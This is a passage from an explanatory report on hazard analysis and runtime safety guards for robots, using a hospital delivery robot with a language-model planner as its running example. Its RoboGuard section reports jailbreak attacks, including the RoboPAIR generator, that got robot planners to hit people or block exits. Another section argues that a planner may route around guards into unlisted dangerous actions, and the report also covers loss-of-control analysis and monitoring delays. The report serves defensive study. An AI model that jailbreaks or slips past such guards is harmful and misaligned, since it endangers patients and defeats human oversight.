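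Sulaman and colleagues' own comparison, of hazard analyses of a car's collision avoidance system, gave a more even result. One researcher had applied STPA in an earlier study. A second researcher, who had not seen the results, applied FMEA using the same documents. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21, for a total of 30 different hazards, with 13 in common. FMEA alone identified eight, and STPA alone identified nine or eleven, depending on how one counts two broad STPA hazards that each match two narrower FMEA ones.

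Those eight hazards are evidence against the view that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. FMEA also found many software hazards, and about a quarter of the shared hazards involved interactions between components, which FMEA is said to overlook. STPA did have some advantage with interactions, since two of the hazards that only STPA found involved them and none of FMEA's eight did. It also gave more detailed causes. But only one analyst used each method, so any of these differences could be due to the analyst. The researchers also had no accident records to show which of the 30 hazards mattered.

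*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had more participants. The researchers divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods in turn, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS). The students had two hours of training for each method and two hours for each analysis, and they didn't know the researchers' hypotheses. Each method's average comes from three group reports.

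| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA's lead over both other methods in the first column was statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure recall, but they had no list of correct answers. They divided the number of safety requirements that groups reported with one method by the total reported with all three. The three averages add up to 1 (0.231 + 0.326 + 0.443), so a requirement that two groups reported apparently counted twice. A longer list scores higher, whether or not its entries would prevent an accident.

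The share of types is less sensitive to length, and STPA scored only slightly higher than FMEA on that measure. The researchers took the types partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. The STPA groups also took longer, and per minute of work they reported only about 10% more than the FMEA groups.

The extra time seems to conflict with the fertiliser study, where STPA took less than half as long as HAZOP. Experience may explain the difference, since the fertiliser team had used STPA in industry for over a decade. Leveson also says comparisons in other industries found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once analysts had training and practice.

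None of these four comparisons had two STPA teams analyse the same system, so none can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people who used it. A better test would give several HAZOP teams and several STPA teams the pre-launch documents for a delivery robot that has been in service for some years. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used would then check each team's hazard list against the incidents that occurred after launch.

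Researchers running such a test would need to score about 90 independent incidents for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one method anticipated 50% of incidents and the other 70%. The fertiliser study had one incident, but the radiotherapy department in Erlangen collected 133 relevant reports in about 15 months, so a study of this size is feasible.

### Objections to the theory and the method

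STAMP's broad notion of control makes the theory hard to refute. For example, HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* attributes releases of hazardous substances to a failure to control process conditions adequately, especially during normal operation. This fits STAMP, but it would be equally true if every release had begun with a cracked valve, so it doesn't favour STAMP over a theory based on component failures.

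Leveson replies that every accident model imposes a pattern on events, and that the older models are partly arbitrary too. An investigator who describes an accident as a chain of events has to choose how far back the chain goes and which conditions to include. Leveson had found the same weakness in an earlier three-level model of her own. When she applied it to eight aerospace accidents, it helped to separate events from explanations but gave little help in choosing either.

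This is a good defence of STAMP as a way to organise questions, but it doesn't make the theory testable. Researchers can test the theory indirectly through STPA's predictions. If competent STPA teams repeatedly failed to foresee accidents that HAZOP teams foresaw, that would count against the method and weaken the case for the theory behind it. Researchers would have to define "competent" in advance, because otherwise supporters could blame every miss on the team.

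Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst. Sulaman and colleagues think it highly likely that two analysts with the same information will get different results, whatever the method. Thomas developed a formal procedure for STPA because analysts had been applying it ad hoc. Leveson replies that fault trees depend on the analysts' imagination, while STPA gives them criteria to follow.

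STPA's criteria should at least make analysts consider the same categories, but two teams could still choose different hazards and draw different control structures. Researchers have measured how much teams disagree when they use the older methods, as with the two antibiotic teams. Supporters of STPA need similar figures to show that their criteria reduce this disagreement.

STPA also produces long lists. In *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, Stoll (2020) applied it to parts of a German research aircraft. The unsafe control actions for the start phase alone fill 13 tables, and Stoll worked out detailed loss scenarios for only the first six actions. Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA, unlike FMEA, has no step for ranking hazards by risk.

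Older methods produce long lists too. The HAZOP of the fertiliser plant led to 436 actions, and Leveson notes that a version of FMEA identified about 5,000 items on the Space Shuttle whose failure could destroy it, alone or together with the failure of their backups. Fleming and colleagues argue that STPA saves effort because analysts start from hazards, so they can ignore failures that harm nobody and stop refining a cause once they have an effective remedy.

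Leveson agrees with Thomas that hardly any of the boxes in a fault tree for a software-intensive system can be given a meaningful probability, although MITRE's report claimed to have quantified its tree. But a manufacturer that can afford only one more guard still has to decide which hazard to address. STPA links each unsafe command to the losses it could cause, so the manufacturer can at least prioritize commands that could kill someone over those that would only delay a meal.

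The manufacturer can also estimate how often a dangerous context occurs, even if nobody can estimate how often the software will go wrong in it. Suppose each delivery robot passes through 60 fire doorways a day and spends four seconds in each. That makes four minutes a day, or about 0.3% of the time. If the hospital has ten fire alarms a year at random times, a given robot will be in a fire doorway when an alarm starts about once in 36 years. In a fleet of twelve, this will happen to one robot about every three years.

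## Guards beneath controllers whose tasks are open-ended

So far, the delivery robot's planner has only had to move a cabinet between known places. Suppose the manufacturer keeps the four guards unchanged but adds an arm that can lift 2 kilograms and installs a new planner built on a language model, so that anyone on a ward can ask the robot aloud for anything. The robot now has an open-ended controller, meaning one whose tasks and methods the designers did not fix in advance.

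The arm adds some ordinary hazards. It can hit, pinch and drop things. When it reaches out, it also shifts the robot's weight, so the tilt cut-off may act too late. An FMEA or a HAZOP would probably find most of these hazards.

Hazards that come from requests are harder to guard against. A patient asks the robot to stop the beeping by the bed, and it silences the alarm on a drug pump. A visitor asks it to bring water to a patient who must not drink before surgery. A nurse asks for "Mrs Khan's tablets" on a ward with two Mrs Khans. No guard is triggered in any of these cases, because the robot moves slowly over a level floor, bumps into nobody and does what somebody asked.

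### Listing functions no longer works

The older methods start from a fixed set of parts or functions. The analyst who applied HAZOP to the MIRAS walking aid considered 993 deviations in less than half a month. Suppose the new robot can perform 20 kinds of action on 200 kinds of object in 50 kinds of place. Applying six guide words to each of the 200,000 combinations gives 1.2 million deviations. At the MIRAS pace, one analyst would need about 50 years to consider them, for single-step tasks alone.

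Analysts can shorten the job by grouping similar objects, or by listing hazards instead of tasks. "A patient receives something harmful to them" covers both the wrong tablets and the glass of water. The hazard list can stay short, but the guard still has to detect each hazard on it. The contact strip, scanner and tilt sensor give the same readings whichever Mrs Khan the tablets belong to.

A new sensor can sometimes solve this. The robot could keep medicines in a locked drawer that opens only when the code on a patient's wristband matches the code on the packet. That guard is almost as simple as the bumper, because the hospital has already recorded whose tablets they are as codes that a program can compare. The same guard would not work for a glass of water, which has no such code.

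*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* shows the same gap in a driving simulation. The researchers gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as a route through a restricted zone, in 108 runs for each type of guard. Three guards that checked only for local dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission within the rules detected 59%. It cut restricted-zone violations from 31% to 15% and raised mission success from 44% to 73%.

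The experiment's design guaranteed the zero, because the local guards had no information about the mission. The better monitor did well partly because the researchers had given it the rules that the faults would break. A monitor that had the mission rules but checked only the car's current state detected 41% of the faults, yet the car completed no more missions than it did without a guard, because the monitor often detected faults too late for the car to recover.

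### A worked mix of tasks

The effect on coverage depends on how often people ask for unfamiliar things and how dangerous those things are. Let tᵢ be the share of operating time that goes to tasks of kind i, λᵢ the rate of dangerous situations during them, and cᵢ the share of those situations that the guards cover. Overall coverage is

c = Σ tᵢλᵢcᵢ / Σ tᵢλᵢ.

In this illustrative example, the old robot did only familiar tasks, which produced 100 dangerous situations per million hours, and its guards covered 95% of them. The new robot spends 5% of its time on new tasks, which produce dangerous situations at ten times that rate, and the guards cover half of those.

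| Per million hours of operation | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Dangerous situations | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| Covered by the guards | 90.25 | 25 | 115.25 |
| Not covered | 4.75 | 25 | 29.75 |

Overall coverage falls from 95% to 115.25 / 145, or about 79%. Uncovered situations rise more sharply, from 5 to about 30 per million hours, and 84% of them come from new tasks, which take up three minutes of each hour.

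If new tasks were no more dangerous than familiar ones, coverage would be 93% instead of 79%. If they stayed ten times as dangerous and grew to 20% of the robot's time, as they might once staff discovered what the robot can do, coverage would drop to 63%. Under the original assumptions, perfect guards for the familiar tasks would raise coverage only to 83%, whereas covering three quarters of the risk in new tasks would raise it to 88%.

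A language-model planner might also make familiar tasks safer. Its training text probably included many warnings about blocked fire exits, so it might avoid parking across one even though that hazard isn't on the list. But halving the hazard rate in familiar tasks would remove only about two of the 30 uncovered situations.

### Planners that search for a way through

A planner searches for a way to finish its task, and it may try another way when a guard stops it. The table doesn't account for this because it treats dangerous situations as random.

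Suppose there are 100 ways to carry out a request, ten of them dangerous, and the guards block the eight dangerous ways on their hazard list. A random fault that picked one of the 100 would pick a dangerous way that the guards don't block 2% of the time. Suppose instead that a planner always takes the quickest way the guards allow. If speed is unrelated to danger, the planner will still take a dangerous way about 2% of the time (2 of the remaining 92). If the ten dangerous ways are also the ten quickest, it will take one of the two unlisted ones every time.

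In a hospital, the dangerous way to do a task is often also the convenient one. Propping a fire door open saves waiting for it, and taking tablets from the nearest trolley saves a trip to the pharmacy. But a planner that weighs safety as well as speed could reject both, even if they were missing from the guard's hazard list, provided it recognised the danger.

Nobody seems to have measured whether real planners reach unlisted hazards more often than random faults do. The argument is a good reason to test this, and a manufacturer could do so by logging what the planner tries next whenever a guard intervenes.

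### RoboGuard and rules written on the spot

If engineers cannot write a rule for every request, a language model could write the rules as situations arise. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guard of this kind. It works in five steps.

1. Before the robot starts, its designers supply a few general rules and a description of the commands it can carry out. In the tests there were three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
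2. As the robot moves, its mapping software maintains a world model, a graph of the places it can reach and the objects it has recognised there.
3. A language model applies each rule to the graph, reasoning step by step in writing, and produces formal constraints. For a fire exit at place 7, the constraint might be □¬goto(place_7), or "never go to place 7". Users' requests do not reach this model, so a malicious user cannot argue with it.
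4. An ordinary program combines the constraints and checks the planner's proposed sequence of actions against them.
5. If the plan obeys all the constraints, the robot carries it out. If not, the program replaces it with a specification made up of the constraints alone.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the last two steps never pass a plan that breaks the constraints. As with the guards that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the proof doesn't show that the constraints are right. Whether they are right depends on the map in step 2 and the language model in step 3.

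The tests of RoboGuard mainly used jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a language model's safety training. They covered seven harmful behaviours, including hitting a person, spying on someone and blocking an emergency exit. Ten wordings of each behaviour, tried in three kinds of simulated environments, made 210 trials per attack. One of the attacks, RoboPAIR, is a program that generates jailbreaks for robots.

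| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with full access to the guard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. RoboGuard also allowed all ten safe tasks tested, but ten is too few to estimate reliably how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

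The emergency exit is the most interesting case because none of the three rules, at least in summary, mentions exits. A 2.3% success rate is about five trials in 210. Even if all five involved blocking an exit (or a road, in the outdoor trials), about 25 other attempts of that kind failed. A general rule about harm therefore seems to cover at least one hazard that would otherwise need its own entry in the hazard list.

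Some constraints were still missing. In certain trials, for example, the model had to work out that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Removing the written reasoning raised RoboPAIR's success rate in the office environments from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The planner and the guard also share a weakness because both used the same language model, GPT-4o, and the same map, much as the delivery robot's planner and speed cap rely on one scanner. Keeping users' requests away from the guard's model protects it from jailbreaks, but if GPT-4o doesn't associate an object with danger, the planner and the guard may both overlook it. Using a different model for the guard would help, though two models trained on much the same text would probably still miss some of the same hazards.

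### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has also tried to build safety judgement into the models that run the robot. One method is a robot constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that steers the model. A handwritten constitution can be incomplete in the same way as a hazard list. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) observes that an earlier constitution was limited because the people who wrote it could not anticipate the many rare unsafe situations.

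*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) therefore describes ways to generate and amend constitutions automatically. The amendments improved the results of both generated and human-written constitutions on ASIMOV, the benchmark it introduces, and tended to make the rules more general. General rules cover more situations but depend more on the model to apply them correctly. "Do not harm the patient" applies to the glass of water, but only if the model has the information that this patient is about to have surgery.

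*SciFi-Benchmark* takes both its constitution and its test from science fiction. If no writer imagined a particular danger, it would be missing from both, so the constitution could score well without covering it.

ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark, draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals and on safety standards for industrial robots (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*). It has three parts.

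- In 319 written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, a model must identify the likeliest injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.
- In 287 short generated videos, it must recognise the danger and identify the last moment at which someone could prevent the injury.
- In 164 generated images, it must point only to objects that it can handle within a stated limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms.

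GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging whether an action made things safer, with a best score of 74%. Accuracy also fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5 when the models had to recognise risks in video. In the image test, the models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

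Those models are now more than a year old, but current ones still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tests models on 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a longer sequence. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, made a completely correct decision in 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the sequence tasks. These figures can't be compared directly with the ASIMOV-2.0 scores, and a partly wrong decision may still be harmless.

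Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and responding to people nearby. Google's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and reports impossible tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

Reasoning time is another difficulty. Jindal and colleagues found that all the models did better on the image test with more reasoning, and smaller, faster models generally scored lower. The delivery robot's guards react in 0.2 seconds. If a model took three seconds to reason about a person in the corridor, the robot would travel 3 metres at full speed before it began to brake. A model can check a plan before the robot sets off, but it is a poor replacement for the bumper. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind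 describes its models' ability to stop when a person approaches as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Where the listing problem goes

Guards that generate their own rules make the hazard list less important, because three general rules can cover some of the cases that would otherwise need many specific ones. But safety then depends on the world model containing the relevant facts and the language model drawing the right conclusion from them, neither of which the bumper needed.

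Suppose the world model contains the necessary facts for 90% of the situations in new tasks that the simple guards miss. If the language model then produces the right constraint 90% of the time, the new guard would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the missed situations. In the worked example, this would raise overall coverage from 79% to 93%, close to its original level.

The second 90% is probably too optimistic, because a planner that recognises a danger will usually avoid it. The guard is needed when the planner goes wrong, and a guard that uses the same model is likely to have trouble with those cases too. If it produced the right constraint in only half of them, overall coverage would be 87%, still a clear improvement on 79%, provided the new guard does not cause too much harm by refusing safe requests.

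Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard depends on its world model. In one of their demonstrations, a jailbroken planner directed a robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard produced no constraints at first because the map contained no people. Once the robot detected a person, the guard generated a constraint and stopped the collision. If the patient lying below the delivery robot's scanner never appeared on the map, the guard would never generate that constraint.

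Engineers also lose the chance to review the rules in advance. A hospital's fire officer can read a list of ten hazards and notice that blocked exits are missing, but can't read constraints that don't exist yet. A manufacturer can at least record RoboGuard's constraints and check them afterwards, because they are formal statements. The fire officer could also test the guard in a range of situations, but somebody has to think of them, and the seven harmful behaviours and 319 scenarios used in testing are also lists. However, a gap in the test doesn't automatically become a gap in the guard.

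### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis drive on roads that other people keep changing, although they do not accept arbitrary requests. In 2026 they repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, and the company's attempts to fix this illustrate that a listed hazard can still be hard to recognise.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 cases. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips again and recalled 3,871 driving systems.

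According to the report, the problem arose because the software failed to detect the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, avoiding one danger led the car into another. This can happen whenever a planner has to weigh several dangers against each other, even if its task isn't open-ended.

Waymo's update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. The company began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a related incident on 6 November, when a car tried to pass highway patrol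 vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had continued despite the earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other cities. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and had no final remedy by the end of November.

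Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn lane incidents, and it provides more than half a million rides a week. Without a count of freeway miles, nobody can tell whether the June update made such incidents rarer. The update did not eliminate them, even though "construction zone" had been on Waymo's list since at least April. That single entry covers many situations, because road crews can close a lane with signs, cones, vehicles or some arrangement that the software has never encountered.

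A second recall, filed the same day, concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed. A car must keep track of the person directing traffic as well as understand the signals.

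Keeping the cars off freeways was a much cruder measure, but it did stop the incidents there. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, however poorly it recognises cones. The restriction also makes passengers' journeys longer.

### STPA applied to general AI systems

Even if nobody can list an open-ended controller's tasks, analysts can still study who is supposed to control it and how. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses AI agents to write code and do research internally. The controlled process is the company's use of those agents, and its controllers include the developers, the monitoring systems and the people who set policy. The losses include people losing control of the company's code or infrastructure, and the hazards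 include safeguards that do not match the model's real capabilities or autonomy.

They built the control structure from published safety frameworks, laws and similar documents, and with the first of the three methods they found about 50 places where it was incomplete or inconsistent. Four control actions, including the authority to pause or restrict an agent, had no named controller. One named controller could expand the use of a model, but no named controller could reduce it. They also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with an agent that acts much faster. An agent that made one change a minute could make 30 before anyone received a warning.

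These questions also apply to the delivery robot. A ward manager might be able to approve a new kind of request, such as handing out tablets, but nobody is responsible for withdrawing that approval after a near miss. An analyst can find this gap without predicting what the robot will be asked to do.

The study demonstrates the methods but doesn't test how well they predict accidents. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a control missing from public documents may exist inside a company, and that other analysts could reasonably draw a different structure. They set aside fault trees and HAZOP partly on the grounds that fault trees trace accidents to failed components, but fault trees can represent more than component failures. They also didn't run the older methods for comparison, so the study can't show that those methods would have missed the gaps it found.

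In September 2026, Anthropic reported a real example of a wrong assumption about controls. It had relied on security tests of its models being isolated from outside systems, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

### What simple guards still limit

Supporters of guards can point out that physical limits hold whatever the planner commands. A cap on the motor current can limit how hard the delivery robot's arm pushes, whether the request came from a nurse, a confused patient or someone using a jailbreak, and the speed cap still protects people in the corridor. Limits on where the robot can go and what it can open can even prevent some harms that depend on meaning. If the robot cannot enter the drug store or open the medicine drawer without a matching wristband, it has far fewer ways to give someone the wrong tablets.

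Critics reply that such limits cover a shrinking share of the risk as the robot becomes more useful. Handing over a cup of tablets takes almost no force, so a force limit that still lets the robot work cannot prevent a mistake with the tablets. Tighter limits on where the robot can operate would help, but each one also rules out some of the tasks the hospital bought it to do.

The worked example supports both sides. With the new tasks, the simple guards cover about 115 dangerous situations per million hours, up from 95, so removing them would do more damage than before. But they also leave about 30 uncovered, up from 5. It was already doubtful that guards made it unnecessary to trust the controller of a robot that fetches linen. If the robot hands out medicine on request, the hospital has to trust the planner's judgement in most of the situations its guards can't detect.

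## Designing guards when the list is known to be incomplete

In every million hours, the delivery robot with its new planner meets about 30 dangerous situations that its guards don't cover, and nobody can name most of them in advance. Engineers can still limit the harm these situations do and find ways to learn about them sooner.

### Inherently safe design

An inherently safe design removes a danger, or makes it too weak to hurt anyone, so no guard has to detect it. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, popularised the idea in the 1970s with the phrase "what you don't have, can't leak". For example, Shell decided after Moerdijk to warm new catalyst without ethylbenzene.

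For a robot, the main choices are speed, padding and mass. Suppose the delivery robot hits someone's leg, and its padding compresses like a spring of stiffness k. The peak force is

F = v√(μk), with μ = mM / (m + M),

where v is the robot's speed, M is its mass and m is the mass of the leg. Halving the speed halves the force, and so does padding that is a quarter as stiff. Halving the robot's mass from 100 to 50 kilograms reduces the force on a 10-kilogram leg by only about 4%, because the leg can swing out of the way. If the leg is against a wall, μ is simply M, and the lighter robot hits 29% less hard. Low mass therefore helps most in crushing accidents.

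None of this depends on why the robot hit the leg. A light robot can also help with a hazard that nobody listed. If a 40-kilogram robot blocks a fire doorway and its brake slips under a firm push, people leaving the building can shove it aside.

The case for such designs relies mostly on physics, and engineers can check the result by driving the finished robot into a force gauge. But they still have to assume how much force a frail patient can bear and how much linen the staff will load into a "light" robot. A brake that slips when someone pushes the robot may also slip on a ramp. If a smaller robot carries half as much, it needs twice as many trips, so total harm falls only if each trip is less than half as harmful.

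### Guards that allow only approved states

Most guards block the states on a list of dangers and allow everything else, so they let through any hazard missing from the list. A permitted-state guard allows only the states on an approved list, so it lets through a hazard only if someone approved it by mistake.

Suppose the delivery robot may stand still for more than 30 seconds only in one of 25 marked bays. This rule keeps it from parking in the fire doorway, the lift entrance or the route to surgery, even if nobody identified those places as dangerous. If an engineer forgets to mark a suitable bay, the robot only has to drive further to park, which is less harmful than leaving people exposed to a forgotten danger.

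In exchange, the engineers have to show that everything on the approved list is safe. Their check covers only what their description of a state includes. If they describe a bay by its position alone, the bay stays approved even after the hospital hangs an evacuation chair on the wall behind it. The guard also needs a way to move a robot that stops outside an approved bay, which makes the guard more complicated than a bumper.

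Open-ended tasks make approval laborious. At one combination of action, object and place per minute, an expert would need about two years of full-time work to approve the new robot's 200,000 combinations. A language model can avoid this work by writing rules on the spot, as in RoboGuard, but then nobody reviews the rules beforehand.

An approved list can also have gaps if it is derived from an incomplete hazard list. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, derive permitted conditions for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, trace its causes with a fault tree, and turn the relevant conditions into measurable limits on rain, fog, lighting and speed. A condition missing from the fault tree therefore gets no limit.

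They also refine the limits with a program that learns from simulated drives, and the results show why people need to review an approved list. One rule forbids speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour, while others allow speeds above 57 in the same light. In very heavy rain, the rules allow those higher speeds when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and forbid them when it is better. These may be misprints or quirks of the simulated drives, but a car that followed them would take more risk in worse conditions.

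### Operating domains and ISO 21448

A machine's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which engineers have analysed and approved it. Narrowing the domain removes unknown hazards as well as known ones, as when Waymo kept its cars off freeways.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a car industry standard for hazards that arise without a fault. These hazards come from a poor specification or from sensors and software that perform inadequately. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples from the delivery robot.

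| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Driving towards a stair | Crossing an empty corridor |
| **Unknown** | Stopping on a black mat in a fire doorway, before anyone has thought of it | Crossing a new type of floor that the sensors happen to read correctly |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) attributes the approach's originality to its explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work the standard requires.

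1. Engineers specify the function and its design.
2. They identify hazardous behaviour, looking beyond the operating domain as well as within it, and set a limit for the remaining risk.
3. They search for weaknesses and for the conditions that trigger them.
4. If the risk is too high, they change or restrict the function and begin again.
5. They test the known hazardous scenarios.
6. They look for unknown ones through exploratory driving and long fleet tests.
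7. After release, they monitor the vehicles and check whether the estimate of remaining risk was right.

Steps 3, 6 and 7 identify hazardous scenarios, and step 4 can make them safe. The amount of driving required in step 6 depends on the limit set in step 2. In the standard's example, an automatic braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose people drive a distance B between such collisions on average, and needless braking occurs at random at a constant rate. A system that just meets the limit then has a probability of e^(−τ/B) of driving a distance τ without braking needlessly. To be 95% confident that the system meets the limit, engineers need about 3B of driving without needless braking.

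By the same calculation, a manufacturer trying to show fewer than one serious injury per million hours would need three million hours without one. Twelve delivery robots running day and night would take about 29 years to reach that total. The planner would change many times by then, so the assumption of a constant rate would fail long before the test ended.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten such tests. All of them had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. A car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests funded the work, which makes this conclusion more credible.

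Finding hazards one at a time can also fail when there are very many rare ones. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them may cost too much. Suppose 1,000 different hazards each occur once per 100,000 hours. After 10,000 hours of testing, engineers would have encountered about 95 of them. Even if they fixed all 95 perfectly, more than 90% of the risk would remain.

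Broad limits can also prevent a lot of useful work. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a driving model with noisy sensor data in six kinds of scenario and found that a single overall limit on noise was stricter than necessary in four of them. A separate limit for each scenario would avoid this, but the car would have to recognise which scenario it was in.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A machine can more easily check its position against a map than detect that conditions no longer resemble those its engineers analysed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this difficulty with a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may contain very few examples of it. The software may also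 have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data. A detector that checked only whether a sign was outside the domain would miss the last two cases.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's camera images are. A small neural network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and it copies badly on images unlike those. The other measures how much the robot's possible next movements vary when its control software generates many of them for the same image.

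They tested this on five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The results depended heavily on how they set the alarm.

| Alarm sounds when | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals pass a sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals pass a strict threshold | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal passes a strict threshold | 93% | 57% |

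Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for the strict threshold on both signals, but only for successful runs in familiar conditions. They prove nothing about missed failures, because that would require examples of failures. Suppose 2% of the delivery robot's trips would go wrong. In 1,000 trips, the sensitive setting would catch about 18 of the 20 failures and raise 343 false alarms, so 95% of its alarms would be false. The strict setting would catch about 12 failures and raise 127 false alarms.

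*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests a newer monitor on a real robot. The monitor reads signals inside the model that controls the robot. It caught 8 of 11 failures in a task at a stove, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, and 8 of 14 in a task with cups. It missed all four attempts that failed at the first cup, because they ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. Each task produced one false alarm in eight successful runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 50%.

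An alarm is useful only if the robot can do something helpful in response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the state of simulated robots at regular points and replayed what happened next under different responses, 128,340 times in all. They then calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if its response is to stop and start the task again. In simplified form, the highest affordable rate is

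f* = p / (1 − p) × S / K,

where p is the share of attempts that would fail, S is the average saving per failing attempt and K is the cost of a needless restart. For one monitor, p was 0.137, S was 0.079 and K was 1.24, with costs measured in resets. It could therefore afford false alarms in about 1% of successful runs, but it raised them in 7%. Even a perfect detector that spotted every failure at once could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%.

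These figures are too pessimistic for safety alarms, because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. If an alarm prevents an injury, S is far larger and many more false alarms are acceptable. A gentler response to an alarm, such as slowing down, also makes K smaller.

The choice of response also affected how many failures were recoverable. In one set of 66 failures, 14 included a point from which carrying on would still have succeeded at least half the time. When the robot could also pause, let go and back away, the number rose to 34. But in another set, the same manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43. A detector that stops the delivery robot whenever something looks unfamiliar would bring back the problem of the fire doorway, and a power cut could make the whole fleet stop at once.

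### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can also watch for signs that the assumptions behind a guard are becoming false. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) calls such a sign a leading indicator. She wants each one to specify the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. Indicators for two of the delivery robot's assumptions could be written as follows.

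| Assumption | Check | Action if it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop within 70 centimetres from full speed | Record the distance whenever a guard brakes, and review the records weekly | Lower the top speed until a technician has repaired the brakes |
| Porters report the robot when it blocks their way | Each month, compare their reports with the robot's own record of long stops in corridors | Ask the porters why they aren't reporting, and add a report button to the robot |

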